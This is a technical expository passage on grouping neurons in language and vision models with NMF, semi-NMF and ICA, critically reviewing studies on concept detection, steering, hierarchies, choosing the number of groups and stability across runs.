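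## Grouping neurons in language models

Jourdan and colleagues made a text classifier's activations non-negative, as NMF requires, by inserting a ReLU and retraining the model. Retraining a large language model just to analyze it is rarely practical, and a model that generates text has no single label to explain. Researchers therefore factorize its activations as they are and try to name the groups from the text that activates them or the words they make more likely.

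### Early attempts

Ecco, a software library for inspecting transformers, includes an early tool for grouping neurons with NMF. The tool puts the MLP neurons of several layers in one table, so a group can contain neurons from different layers. It then runs ordinary NMF, with ten groups by default, and draws each group's coefficients as a small line chart over the tokens. The documentation suggests reducing the roughly 18,000 neurons of DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2, to 32 groups. The groups are computed from text the user supplies, which may be a single passage, so they have the same drawback as groups computed for one photograph.

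Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, wanted directions that keep their meaning across many texts. They studied BERT, which keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token and updates it in each of 12 layers. They pooled these vectors from all layers into one table and approximated it by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\|A-UW\|_F^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,g}U_{ig}, \qquad U\ge 0$$

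$W$ typically has more than 768 directions, each with a length of at most 1 and entries that may be positive or negative. When updating $W$, the researchers gave frequent words less weight, because "the" and "a" would otherwise dominate the result.

Because all layers share the same directions, we can see at which layer a direction acquires its meaning. One direction responds to the word "left". In the input layer it is equally strong for all senses of the word, but by layer 4 it is strong almost only for the verb, as in "the employees left". A simple classifier using only this direction's coefficient in layer 4 could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

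Another direction responds to strings of adjectives. Yun and colleagues started with a sentence that had a coefficient of 9.5 on this direction and replaced its adjectives. The coefficient was 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones and 6.2 with neutral ones, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. The direction seems to combine the grammatical pattern with the tone of a review. These tests changed the input and not the activations, so they don't show whether BERT uses the direction. The directions also aren't groups of MLP neurons, because the columns of this table are entries of the vector that passes between layers.

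### The problem of negative activations

MLP neurons can have negative activations, and Ecco's code sets these to zero before running NMF. In GPT-2 this changes each activation only slightly, because GELU never goes below about −0.17. In the gated layers of newer models, such as Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2, zeroing them would discard much more. It also hides the effect of negative activations, since a neuron with an activation of −2 subtracts twice its output vector from the token's vector, while a neuron at zero adds nothing.

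Suppose two neurons have weights (1, −1) in one group and (1, 1) in another, and their activations on a token are (3, −2). Coefficients of 2.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second reproduce these activations exactly, so the first group dominates. If we set the negative activation to zero, the activations become (3, 0) and both coefficients become 1.5, so neither group dominates.

Other ways to remove negative numbers include adding a constant, which made the results worse on the Wave dataset described earlier, and giving each neuron separate columns for positive and negative activity, which doubles the size of the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. It reports that most work on activations has instead used semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to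 be non-negative.

### Computing and reading the groups

The main study of semi-NMF on MLP neurons is the one by Shafran and colleagues, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They alternate between two updates, both adapted from Ding and colleagues. With the coefficients fixed, the weights are

$$W \leftarrow (U^\top U + \lambda I)^{-1}U^\top A$$

This is least squares with a small constant $\lambda$, which keeps the calculation stable when two groups have almost the same coefficients. With the weights fixed, the coefficients change by the multiplicative rule given earlier for semi-NMF. A token's match with a group is the sum of its activations times the group's weights. The rule divides this match by the match of the token's current reconstruction with the same group, then multiplies the coefficient by the square root of the ratio. In the example above, the token (3, −2) has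 a match of 5 with the first group and 1 with the second. The groups are perpendicular and each has a squared length of 2, so if both coefficients start at 1, the reconstruction has a match of 2 with each group. The square roots of 5/2 and 1/2 change the coefficients to 1.58 and 0.71, and further rounds bring them to 2.5 and 0.5. A token with activations (−1, −2) has a match of −3 with the second group. The rule moves negative matches into the denominator, which leaves zero in the numerator here, so the coefficient becomes zero.

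At every step, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the 1% of each group's weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. A group in Llama-3.1-8B then contains about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2, which has smaller layers, they keep 5%. They also rescale each group so that its squared coefficients sum to 1. Setting small weights to zero can raise the reconstruction error, so Ding and colleagues' proof that the error never rises doesn't cover the full procedure.

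An analyst can name a group in two ways. The first is to read the passages where its coefficient is highest. For example, one Llama group has high coefficients on "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate", and another on phrases such as "enacted curfews" and "implement a comprehensive framework".

The second way uses the MLP's output weights. Since neuron $j$ adds the vector $v_j$ to the token's vector in proportion to its activation, the whole group adds

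$$f_g = \sum_j W_{gj}\,v_j$$

At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns a token's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Multiplying $f_g$ by this matrix shows which words the group directly promotes or suppresses. Suppose a group has a weight of 2 on one neuron and −1 on another. If the first neuron's vector raises the scores of "Monday" and "Friday" by 1 each and the second's raises only the score of "Friday" by 1, the group raises "Monday" by 2 and "Friday" by 1. This calculation skips the layers between the group and the unembedding matrix, so it is more informative for groups near the end of the model. The researchers used it to describe groups in later layers and used passages for those in early layers.

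### Do the groups detect concepts?

To fit the groups, Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public online catalogue of SAE features. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each concept, then factorized the activations that these 200 sentences produced in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They tried 100, 200, 300 and 400 groups.

GPT-4o-mini then described each group from the passages with the highest coefficients. For every description, the researchers generated five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. They compared the group's weights with the activations of each token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The highest similarity in a sentence became that sentence's value, and the detection score is

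$$S = \log\frac{\text{average value for concept sentences}}{\text{average value for neutral sentences}}$$

A score of 0 means no difference. With natural logarithms, 0.7 means that the concept sentences match the group about twice as well.

More than 75% of the groups scored above zero. Average scores in Llama were 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. The researchers suggest that the first layer is easiest because few attention layers have mixed information from other tokens into its activations. Scores usually rose with the number of groups, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell. This may mean the layer had fewer meaningful concepts to find in these sentences.

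The groups scored about as well as or better than features from two public collections of SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. They scored better than features from SAEs that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. But the score depends on a ratio, so it doesn't show how strong a match is. Similarities of 0.10 and 0.01 give the same score as 0.80 and 0.08. A group limited to 1% of the neurons may have almost no similarity to a neutral sentence, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. The score also ignores the threshold an SAE uses to decide whether a feature is active.

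### Can the groups steer the model?

Steering tests whether a group affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group while the model continued the sentence. They used seven strengths, chosen by how much each changed the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence. Since a group may suppress its concept, they also steered in the opposite direction. They generated eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 texts per group.

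GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. A text with 0.3 for the concept and 1.5 for fluency gets 0.5. The researchers kept each group's best result over the 14 settings, so these scores are higher than a single fixed setting would give. On 50 of the judged texts, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's.

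With 100 groups per layer, semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which did better than SAEs in *AxBench*. The researchers computed each difference-in-means direction from 72 sentences that express the concept and 72 neutral ones. They suggest that such a direction also picks up unrelated topics in the concept sentences, while a factorization can put those topics into other groups.

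The absolute scores were low. The table gives the average combined score in Llama, depending on the share of weights each group keeps.

| Weights kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The scores run from 0 to 2, so these averages mean that steering with a typical group either barely brings its concept into the text or makes the text incoherent. The standard deviations are mostly about 0.3, roughly as large as the averages, so some groups steer much better than others. In layer 0, the main problem was fluency, because a change there passes through every later layer.

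Smaller groups steered better in all five layers. Keeping 10% of the weights gave higher detection scores in four of the six layers the researchers tested, although they call 1% the best setting for detection too.

Shafran and colleagues found that the choice of starting values had little effect on average steering scores. Scores with random values, k-means and an SVD as the start differed by at most 0.06 in any layer. Runs started from k-means needed about 1,500 rounds on average, compared with 2,500 from the SVD and 3,300 from random values. Detection scores differed more. In the last layer, they averaged 0.85 with k-means and slightly under 0.5 with the other two, though they varied widely between groups. The three starts may have found different groups even where their average scores were similar.

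### Was the comparison fair?

The sentences used to fit semi-NMF gave it an advantage over the public SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote each one to express a particular concept strongly, and semi-NMF used 100 groups to describe text about 20 such concepts. The public SAEs have tens of thousands of features and were trained on large, general collections of text. A language model also wrote the sentences for the detection test, so they were probably more like the fitting sentences than like ordinary web pages.

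The researchers took 100 features at random from each public SAE and didn't select the best semi-NMF groups either, so in that respect the comparison was even. But one of 100 groups has to cover much more of the text than one of tens of thousands of features, and a broad concept is probably easier to express after "I think that" than a very narrow one. Choosing SAE features carefully can also greatly improve steering, as Jørgensen and Hansen found. The result therefore compares typical groups with typical features, but an analyst steering a model would not pick a feature at random.

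Training SAEs on the same 200 sentences removes the difference in data, but these SAEs were unusual. Each had only 100 features, whereas SAEs normally have more features than the layer has neurons and learn from far more text. Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable. Weak sparsity penalties gave features active almost everywhere, and strong ones left many features that never activated. They still put considerable effort into this baseline, training 252 SAEs and choosing among 2,520 saved versions. We can conclude that semi-NMF works better than an SAE when there is little data and the analyst wants few groups.

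Difference-in-means had a different disadvantage. In the early layers, the concept descriptions came from semi-NMF groups or SAE features, so difference-in-means had to reproduce a concept derived from another method's direction. In the later layers, the test was partly circular for every method, because the descriptions came from the words that a direction promotes, and the test checked whether amplifying that direction produced text that fit the description.

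The study leaves out PCA and ICA on the grounds that earlier work found them weaker than SAEs in causal tests. It cites two papers described earlier, one by Cunningham and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues. Both groups steered or edited models with PCA directions, but neither did so with ICA.

The researchers argue for semi-NMF partly from its scores and partly because it identifies specific neurons. Each semi-NMF group is a short list of neurons, and its coefficients show which tokens it came from, while an SAE trained on MLP outputs gives a direction without identifying the neurons that produce it. The researchers stayed close to the *AxBench* procedure, but couldn't use its fixed list of concepts because each unsupervised method finds different ones. They tested fewer than 500 groups and leave open whether the method works with thousands.

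### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Listing the neurons in each group lets researchers see how related groups overlap. The groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. The groups for Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the groups for the other five days. Shafran and colleagues chose this example because earlier research had found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle.

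To test what these neurons do, they gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the shared neurons or those exclusive to one day. They measured the change in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising one word's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the day itself | Change for the other days |
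|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | 2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Friday only | 1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Sunday only | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The shared neurons raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day the most and lowered all the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6 and Saturday's raised "Sunday" by 0.7.

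Some of the exclusive neurons work mainly by suppressing other days. Tuesday's exclusive neurons raise "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lower every other day by at least 2.2. If the effects of the two sets add up, the shared neurons and Tuesday's exclusive neurons would together raise "Tuesday" by 6.2 and "Friday", the day with the second-largest increase, by 3.6. The experiment amplified the sets separately, so this sum is only a guess about their combined effect.

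This is better evidence for the groups than the steering scores, because it tests a specific prediction for every combination of neurons and days, and nearly all the predictions hold. But it covers only one small family of words and one prompt, and it reports logits only for the seven day names. The shared neurons might also raise the logits of "January" or "yesterday", which would make "day of the week" too narrow a name. Amplifying random sets of the same number of neurons would show how much such changes vary by chance.

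### Are broad groups built from narrow ones?

Shafran and colleagues also looked for hierarchies by factorizing the groups themselves. They treat $W$ as a new table and approximate it with fewer, broader groups:

$$W \approx CW', \qquad C\ge 0, \qquad \text{so}\qquad A\approx UCW'$$

Repeating this reduces 400 groups to 200, 100 and 50. The researchers then adjust all the matrices together by gradient descent to reduce the final error. On sentences about time in GPT-2 Small, the groups for single days merged into groups for the middle and end of the week, and then into a "day of the week" group. SAEs show the reverse pattern, called feature splitting, where one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several features of a larger one. The researchers think both patterns may reflect how the model combines neurons.

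Reducing 400 groups to 200 always produces a tree, so a tree alone is not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. To test for a hierarchy, the researchers compiled 873 sentences about objects and their parts, such as cars and tyres. They reduced 500 groups to 200 and called a narrow group the child of a broad one if it supplied at least 2.5% of the broad group's total coefficients in $C$ (an equal share would be 0.2%). They amplified each group separately and counted how many of the ten words that each child raised most were among the 50 that its parent raised most.

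In Llama, the average coverage across 93 parents was 0.46, compared with 0.05 when the researchers paired each parent with random narrow groups. In Gemma, the average across 67 parents was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for random groups. Different children of the same parent promoted almost entirely different words. The researchers call this strong evidence that the hierarchy is present in the model's activations and is not an artifact of the factorization.

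Much of this overlap follows from how the parents are built, however. If each child has only one parent, the least-squares solution for parent $p$ is

$$w'_p = \frac{\sum_c C_{cp}\,w_c}{\sum_c C_{cp}^2}$$

where $w_c$ are the weights of the children. The parent is therefore a weighted sum of its children. Take a "tyre" group and an "engine" group that each raise ten different words by 4 logits through their direct effect on the output. With equal coefficients of 1, the parent is their average and raises all 20 words by 2. If neither child strongly affects any other words, all 20 will be among the parent's top 50 and the coverage will be 1. The same would happen if we averaged two unrelated groups, such as "tyre" and "Tuesday".

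Coverage is lower in practice because children can have more than one parent, the method cuts off small weights, and later layers don't simply add up the effects. Coverage also has a ceiling, because 50 words can include the top ten words of at most five children when those words are all different. With ten such children, it can't exceed 0.5.

The random pairs show that parents resemble the groups they were made from more than other groups, which we would expect anyway. A more informative control would average randomly chosen groups into artificial parents and measure their coverage in the same way. If their coverage were just as high, the test would not be evidence of hierarchy. The shared neurons of the weekday groups are better evidence, because the first factorization doesn't require related concepts to share neurons. The researchers hand-picked the other trees they show.

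### Networks of neurons from independent component analysis

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. The method comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use ICA to find functional networks, sets of regions that repeatedly become active together. In the layout used here, tokens are rows and the columns from all layers are placed side by side. Liu and colleagues drop the small weights in each row of $W$ and treat what remains as a network.

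They use "neurons" to mean the entries of each MLP layer's output vector, after multiplication by the output weights. GPT-2 has 768 of these in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 in total, compared with 3,072 MLP neurons per layer in the usual sense. Their networks are therefore sets of output entries, and we can't compare them neuron by neuron with the semi-NMF groups.

The researchers first asked whether the same networks recur. They computed ten template networks from a large sample of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. Then they analysed 100 further texts of each kind one at a time and counted the networks that were similar to a template. They called two networks similar if they shared more than 20% of the distinct neurons across both. Two networks of 30 neurons each with 10 in common are exactly at this limit, so similar networks may differ in most of their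 neurons.

The matches total 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen and 19 for ChatGLM. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components from a short text are too few to recover the templates. They didn't test this with more components on longer texts. The simpler reading of the ChatGLM result is that this method found almost no recurring networks in that model.

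Second, the researchers tested whether the model's performance depends on the networks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks and compared its accuracy after removing the neurons in ten networks, less than 2% of all neurons, with its accuracy after removing a random 15%. They also tried keeping only the neurons that belong to at least one of 512 networks. The tasks in the table are classifying news by topic (AG News), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

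| Task | Normal | Random 15% removed | Ten networks removed | Only 512 networks kept (neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% | 86.1% (1,606) |
| SST-2 | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% | 91.6% (1,357) |
| QNLI | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% | 87.2% (3,651) |
| MNLI | 68.5% | 68.8% | 60.0% | 52.9% (816) |

The networks contain neurons that GPT-2 depends on, but some networks matter much more than others. On AG News, removing one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while removing another of 37 lowered it only to 85.4%.

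The random neurons are a weak control because they don't match the networks in activity. In this version of ICA, the weights are in the original units of the activations, so a neuron whose values vary a lot tends to get large weights and be kept in a network. Removing very active neurons would probably worsen the model's performance whether or not they form a network. A fairer control would remove neurons that vary just as much but either belong to no network or are drawn from a random mixture of networks.

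The two larger models' failures suggest general damage. After the researchers removed ten networks, Qwen scored zero on five of seven tasks, including SST-2, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. It had evidently stopped producing usable answers. In a summarization example with ChatGLM, removing one network of 4,016 neurons left a mostly readable summary, while removing another of 2,141 produced a single meaningless sentence. These experiments identify neurons that the model needs, but not what each network does.

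Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance. On AG News, keeping 830 of GPT-2's neurons (9%) gave 84.6% accuracy. GPT-2 needed 15% to match its normal accuracy on SST-2, and even 40% fell slightly short on QNLI. The study gives no results for keeping random neurons or just the most active ones. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 69.13% with 64 or more networks kept. Calling every sentence grammatical gives the same score, so this result probably doesn't show that the models could still do the task.

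Later studies find such networks with canonical ICA, a variant of ICA designed for data from many subjects, and use them for practical tasks that don't require understanding the networks. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses them to decide which parts of a model to keep when making it smaller. *FNF* (2026) compares the networks of two models to determine whether the models belong to the same family.

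### Follow-up work on semi-NMF

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses semi-NMF as one step in removing a concept from a language model. The method factorizes the MLP activations of each layer separately, picks out the groups specific to the concept, and edits the MLP weights to erase them. Another step edits the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. A good result would be only indirect evidence for the groups, since the embedding edits may account for part of it.

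*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations, but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) rates several methods for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons in vision models. It credits semi-NMF with producing units that are more coherent than the original neurons, but classes it as unstable because repeated runs don't give similar results.

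Their own method avoids reconstruction error by splitting neurons instead of grouping them. It divides a neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one for each thing the neuron responds to, so that the subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's input. The network's output therefore stays exactly the same. However, splitting gives the analyst more units to inspect, while semi-NMF reduces a layer of 14,336 neurons to a few hundred groups.

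## How far the groups depend on the analyst's choices

Two runs of a factorization can give different groups for the same network. Sometimes this happens because the search stops at different local optima. But even a search that always found a global optimum could still give different groups, because quite different groups can reproduce the same activations exactly.

### When several answers fit

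In the earlier four-by-four example, one position contained both an animal and a car, and the other three contained only one of them. Suppose instead that we have two positions and both contain an animal and a car:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&3\\4&2&1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&3\\4&2&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

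The first factorization has the animal and car groups. The second uses the two rows as groups, which an analyst might name "animal with car" and "large animal with car". Infinitely many other factorizations lie between these two. For example, the groups (6, 3, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2, 6) fit exactly, with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4 at the first position and 0.6 and 0.2 at the second.

All of these reproduce the table exactly, so neither reconstruction error nor fidelity gives a reason to prefer one. Similarly, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

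The choice between the two factorizations therefore depends on the analyst's other preferences. An analyst who wants sparse groups would choose the first, because half its weights are zero, while one who wants sparse coefficients would choose the second. Convex NMF can only return the second, because it builds groups by mixing rows, and every mixture of these rows contains both an animal and a car.

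### Data that fix the answer

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) describes the problem geometrically. The non-negative mixtures of the groups form a cone. Every row of $A$ must lie inside this cone, and the cone must lie inside the positive orthant, the region where no channel is negative. If there is space between the data and the edge of the orthant, we can widen or narrow the cone and still contain all the data, and each new cone is another factorization. The space disappears if some of the data are spread across the faces of the orthant, where at least one channel is zero.

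NMF has only one solution, up to the order and scale of the groups, for synthetic collections of images that meet two requirements. The first, called separated support or separability, is that each part has something of its own, which for activations would be a channel that no other part uses. The second, factorial sampling, is that the parts appear in all their combinations.

The four-by-four example shows why. Its table has rank two, so in any exact factorization with two groups, each group is an amount $a$ of animal plus an amount $b$ of car. Only the animal uses the ear channel, so a negative $a$ would give the group a negative ear weight, which NMF doesn't allow. Likewise, $b$ can't be negative because only the car uses the window channel. Since no group can have a negative amount of car to cancel another's, NMF can reproduce the animal-only position only if one group is purely animal.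 For the same reason, the car-only position requires a purely car group. The two-row table above also has a channel for each concept that the other doesn't use, but it has no animal-only or car-only position, so its groups are not unique.

ReLU layers can meet the condition because they output exact zeros. The sampling requirement is harder to meet, since ears and fur may never appear separately. In deep layers, each position also depends on a large area of the image, so few positions respond to just one thing. Under superposition, a layer has more features than channels, so it can't give each feature a private channel. The argument fails at its first step for semi-NMF, which allows a negative ear weight.

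An analyst can't directly check that every group appears alone at some position without knowing the true groups, but can make this more plausible by including inputs that show things separately, such as a car without a dog. If the condition holds, a program can find the groups in polynomial time by searching for those positions, even with some noise, although NMF is NP-hard in general.

### Choosing the number of groups

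Even data that meet this condition give a unique answer only for the right $k$. With $k = 3$, NMF can reproduce the four-by-four table exactly using any of these sets of groups: animal, wheel and window; ear, snout and car; or animal, car and "animal with car". With $k = 1$, it has to merge the animal and the car into one group.

Sajjad and colleagues describe the same trade-off for clustering, where too few clusters group dissimilar neurons together and too many separate similar ones. An analyst who reads the groups may not notice that there are too many. Mahner and colleagues, whose method factorizes a table of similarities between inputs, warn that surplus dimensions may fit noise and still look meaningful.

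The simplest way to choose $k$ is to plot the reconstruction error. The lowest possible error never rises as $k$ grows, so analysts can't choose $k$ just by minimizing the error, and they look for a bend after which adding groups reduces it only slightly. The four-by-four table has an obvious bend, because the error falls from 16.3 to zero at $k = 2$. Noisy activations may give a smooth curve that two analysts would read differently.

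A more practical criterion is fidelity, where the analyst chooses the smallest $k$ that preserves the network's output well enough for their purpose. CRAFT makes the initial choice of $k$ less critical by splitting vague groups afterwards.

A third option is to run the factorization several times for each $k$ and check whether the groups recur. It makes more sense to look for the largest $k$ at which the runs still agree than for the most stable $k$, because a single group that merges everything may recur every time.

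### Predicting hidden entries

The analyst can also hide part of $A$, fit the groups to the rest and see which $k$ best predicts the hidden part. Hiding whole rows doesn't work well, because the analyst has to fit new coefficients to the same activations being predicted. With one group per neuron, the error on hidden rows would be zero. The analyst has to hide individual entries instead.

Mahner and colleagues do this for a similarity table $S \approx UU^\top$. For each candidate $k$ they solve

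$$\min_{U\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\big\|M\odot(S-UU^\top)\big\|_F^2$$

where $M$ is 1 for the entries used in fitting and 0 for the hidden ones. They divide the entries into five parts, hide each part in turn, and repeat the procedure five times, which makes 25 fits per candidate. They choose the $k$ with the lowest average error on the hidden entries and fit the full table again.

Ordinary cross-validation has a flaw here, because the entries of a low-rank table are not independent. Suppose $k = 1$ and three inputs have coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. The similarity between inputs 2 and 3 is 6. If we hide it, we can still work it out from the other entries:

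$$S_{23} = \frac{S_{12}\,S_{13}}{S_{11}} = \frac{2\times 3}{1} = 6$$

A similar formula holds for larger $k$. Without noise, the error on hidden entries therefore reaches zero at the true $k$ and can stay at zero for every larger $k$, so the curve has no clear minimum. Mahner and colleagues prove that a small fraction of the entries can determine the rest. Their table for the image model CLIP covers 1,854 images, or about 1.7 million pairs. With 40 groups, the diagonal and about 73,000 well-placed pairs, roughly 4% of the total, would be enough.

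To fix this, they discard some of the table before cross-validation starts. They look for the smallest share of entries that preserves at least 90% of the table's stable leading structure, as measured by its eigenvalues, and aim to train on that share. In simulations where the true number of dimensions was known, this recovered it more accurately than two standard methods, which are finding a bend in the eigenvalues and comparing them with those of random data.

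The simulations support the procedure better than the theory does. The aim was to keep the training set too small to determine the hidden entries, but for CLIP the chosen training share was 71%, far above 4%. The procedure probably works because real tables are noisy. The training entries don't determine the noise in the hidden ones, so groups that fit noise make the predictions worse.

The selected number of dimensions, $k$, ranged from 2 for people's judgments of 92 images to 268 for associations between 8,647 words. On a dataset where people picked the odd one out of three objects, the method selected 35 dimensions, while an established model used 66. The two predicted new choices almost equally well (63.97% and 64.12% accuracy), so predictive accuracy alone leaves the number of dimensions uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

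Mahner and colleagues regard the groups as fairly tolerant of a wrong $k$. Under several assumptions, they prove that using $k$ groups when the true number is $k^*$ causes a relative error in $U$ of at least

$$\left(1-\left(\frac{k}{k^*}\right)^{1/4}\right)^2$$

With twice as many groups, the error is at least 3.6%, but it could be much larger.

Hiding entries of the activation matrix causes the same problem. A table with $n$ rows, $d$ columns and rank $k$ has only $k(n+d-k)$ free values. For the AlphaZero tables described earlier, with 640,000 rows, 256 columns and 36 groups, that is 14% of the number of entries.

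### The limit at one group per neuron

NMF has no error left to reduce once every neuron has its own group. This is a serious limit if superposition is common.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). When only the (1, 1) feature is present, at a strength of 2, the activations are (2, 2). Two single-neuron groups reproduce this exactly with coefficients of 2 and 2, so the analyst never discovers the (1, 1) feature. Allowing a third group doesn't help by itself, because the two single-neuron groups already give zero error.

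A sparsity penalty can favor one description over the other. If every group has length 1, the coefficients in the single-neuron description add up to 4, while a group for the middle feature needs only one coefficient, 2.83. An SAE would therefore use the second description. That description would be wrong if the first and third features had actually occurred together, since they also give (2, 2).

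### What training would have to produce

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask how a trained network's neurons should relate to the features of its inputs. They assume that a vector $z$ of $n$ hidden variables generates each input through a fixed function that loses no information. The class probabilities depend on a linear function of $z$, in which $n'$ independent directions matter. The network has $m$ neurons followed by a linear layer that predicts the class, and training finds the lowest possible loss.

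If $m \ge n'$, the part of the activations that affects the prediction must be a linear function of $z$. The result doesn't determine which linear function, so each neuron may mix several variables. If $m < n'$, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly, so we can't expect a matrix factorization to recover them exactly.

Zhou and Klindt then give two sets of extra assumptions that allow the individual variables to be recovered. The "complete" case has exactly as many neurons as variables. It assumes that the class comes first and determines how the variables are distributed, as when someone decides on a digit and then draws it. It also assumes that the variables are non-negative and follow exponential distributions, that activations are non-negative and have a fixed variance within each class, and that training penalizes large activations. Under these assumptions, each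 neuron encodes exactly one variable.

Suppose a neuron computes $az_1 + bz_2$ from two independent variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. If we fix the neuron's variance at 1, then $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and its average squared activation is $1 + (a+b)^2$. This average is 2 if the neuron encodes one variable and 3 if it mixes them equally. Without the ban on negative activations, the neuron could use weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and reduce the average to 1. The sign constraint therefore discourages mixing here when large activations are penalised, much as it favours separate parts in NMF.

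In the "sparse" case, at most $s$ of the variables are active at once, and the class depends on them only through a smaller number of combined measurements. If these measurements distinguish every such set of values, a sparse method can in principle recover all the variables from the activations. This requires at least $2s$ neurons, so the example above, with two neurons and three features, works only when one feature is active at a time.

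Zhou and Klindt confirmed these predictions on synthetic data. Neurons aligned with individual variables only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the network ended in a ReLU. In the sparse case, dictionary learning without labels produced variables that correlated at about 0.86 with the true ones when one was active at a time, but it did notably worse when more were active. They also found that more interpretable neurons in one image classifier tended to have closer counterparts in others. That fits the theory, but simple, common features might recur in every network for other reasons. Recordings from two monkeys showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

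The results apply to the last layer before the prediction and describe what training produces, not what NMF finds afterwards. In the complete case, NMF would be unnecessary because each neuron would already be a feature. In the sparse case, an analyst needs more groups than neurons. NMF is most relevant when there are more neurons than variables. In that case, the theory does not specify how the neurons mix the variables, and NMF would still need something like separability to find the right mixture. Zhou and Klindt consider the assumption that a true set of sparse variables exists to be the largest gap between their theory and real data.

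### Same data, different seeds

The order of groups is arbitrary, so an analyst who compares two runs has to pair up their groups first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing $\pi$, and the average similarity of the pairs measures stability:

$$\text{stability}(W, W') = \max_{\pi}\, \frac1k \sum_{g=1}^{k} \cos\big(W_g,\, W'_{\pi(g)}\big)$$

A score of 1 means the groups are the same apart from order and scale. Groups can differ in meaning even when the score is fairly high. For example, the two factorizations of the two-row table score 0.82, although only one has an "animal" group.

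*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured stability on DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, by running each method four times with different random seeds. The table gives results for 2,000 groups, with about 90% of the coefficients at zero. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, and a JumpReLU SAE sets coefficients below a threshold to zero.

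| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The two factorizations were much more stable than the three ordinary SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well. The comparison may exaggerate the difference in stability, because even a wrong pairing gets a positive score when groups resemble one another, and the semi-NMF groups were much more alike than the SAE features. Their stable rank, which is 1 when all groups point the same way, was 5, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. Scoring random pairings would show how much this resemblance raises the scores.

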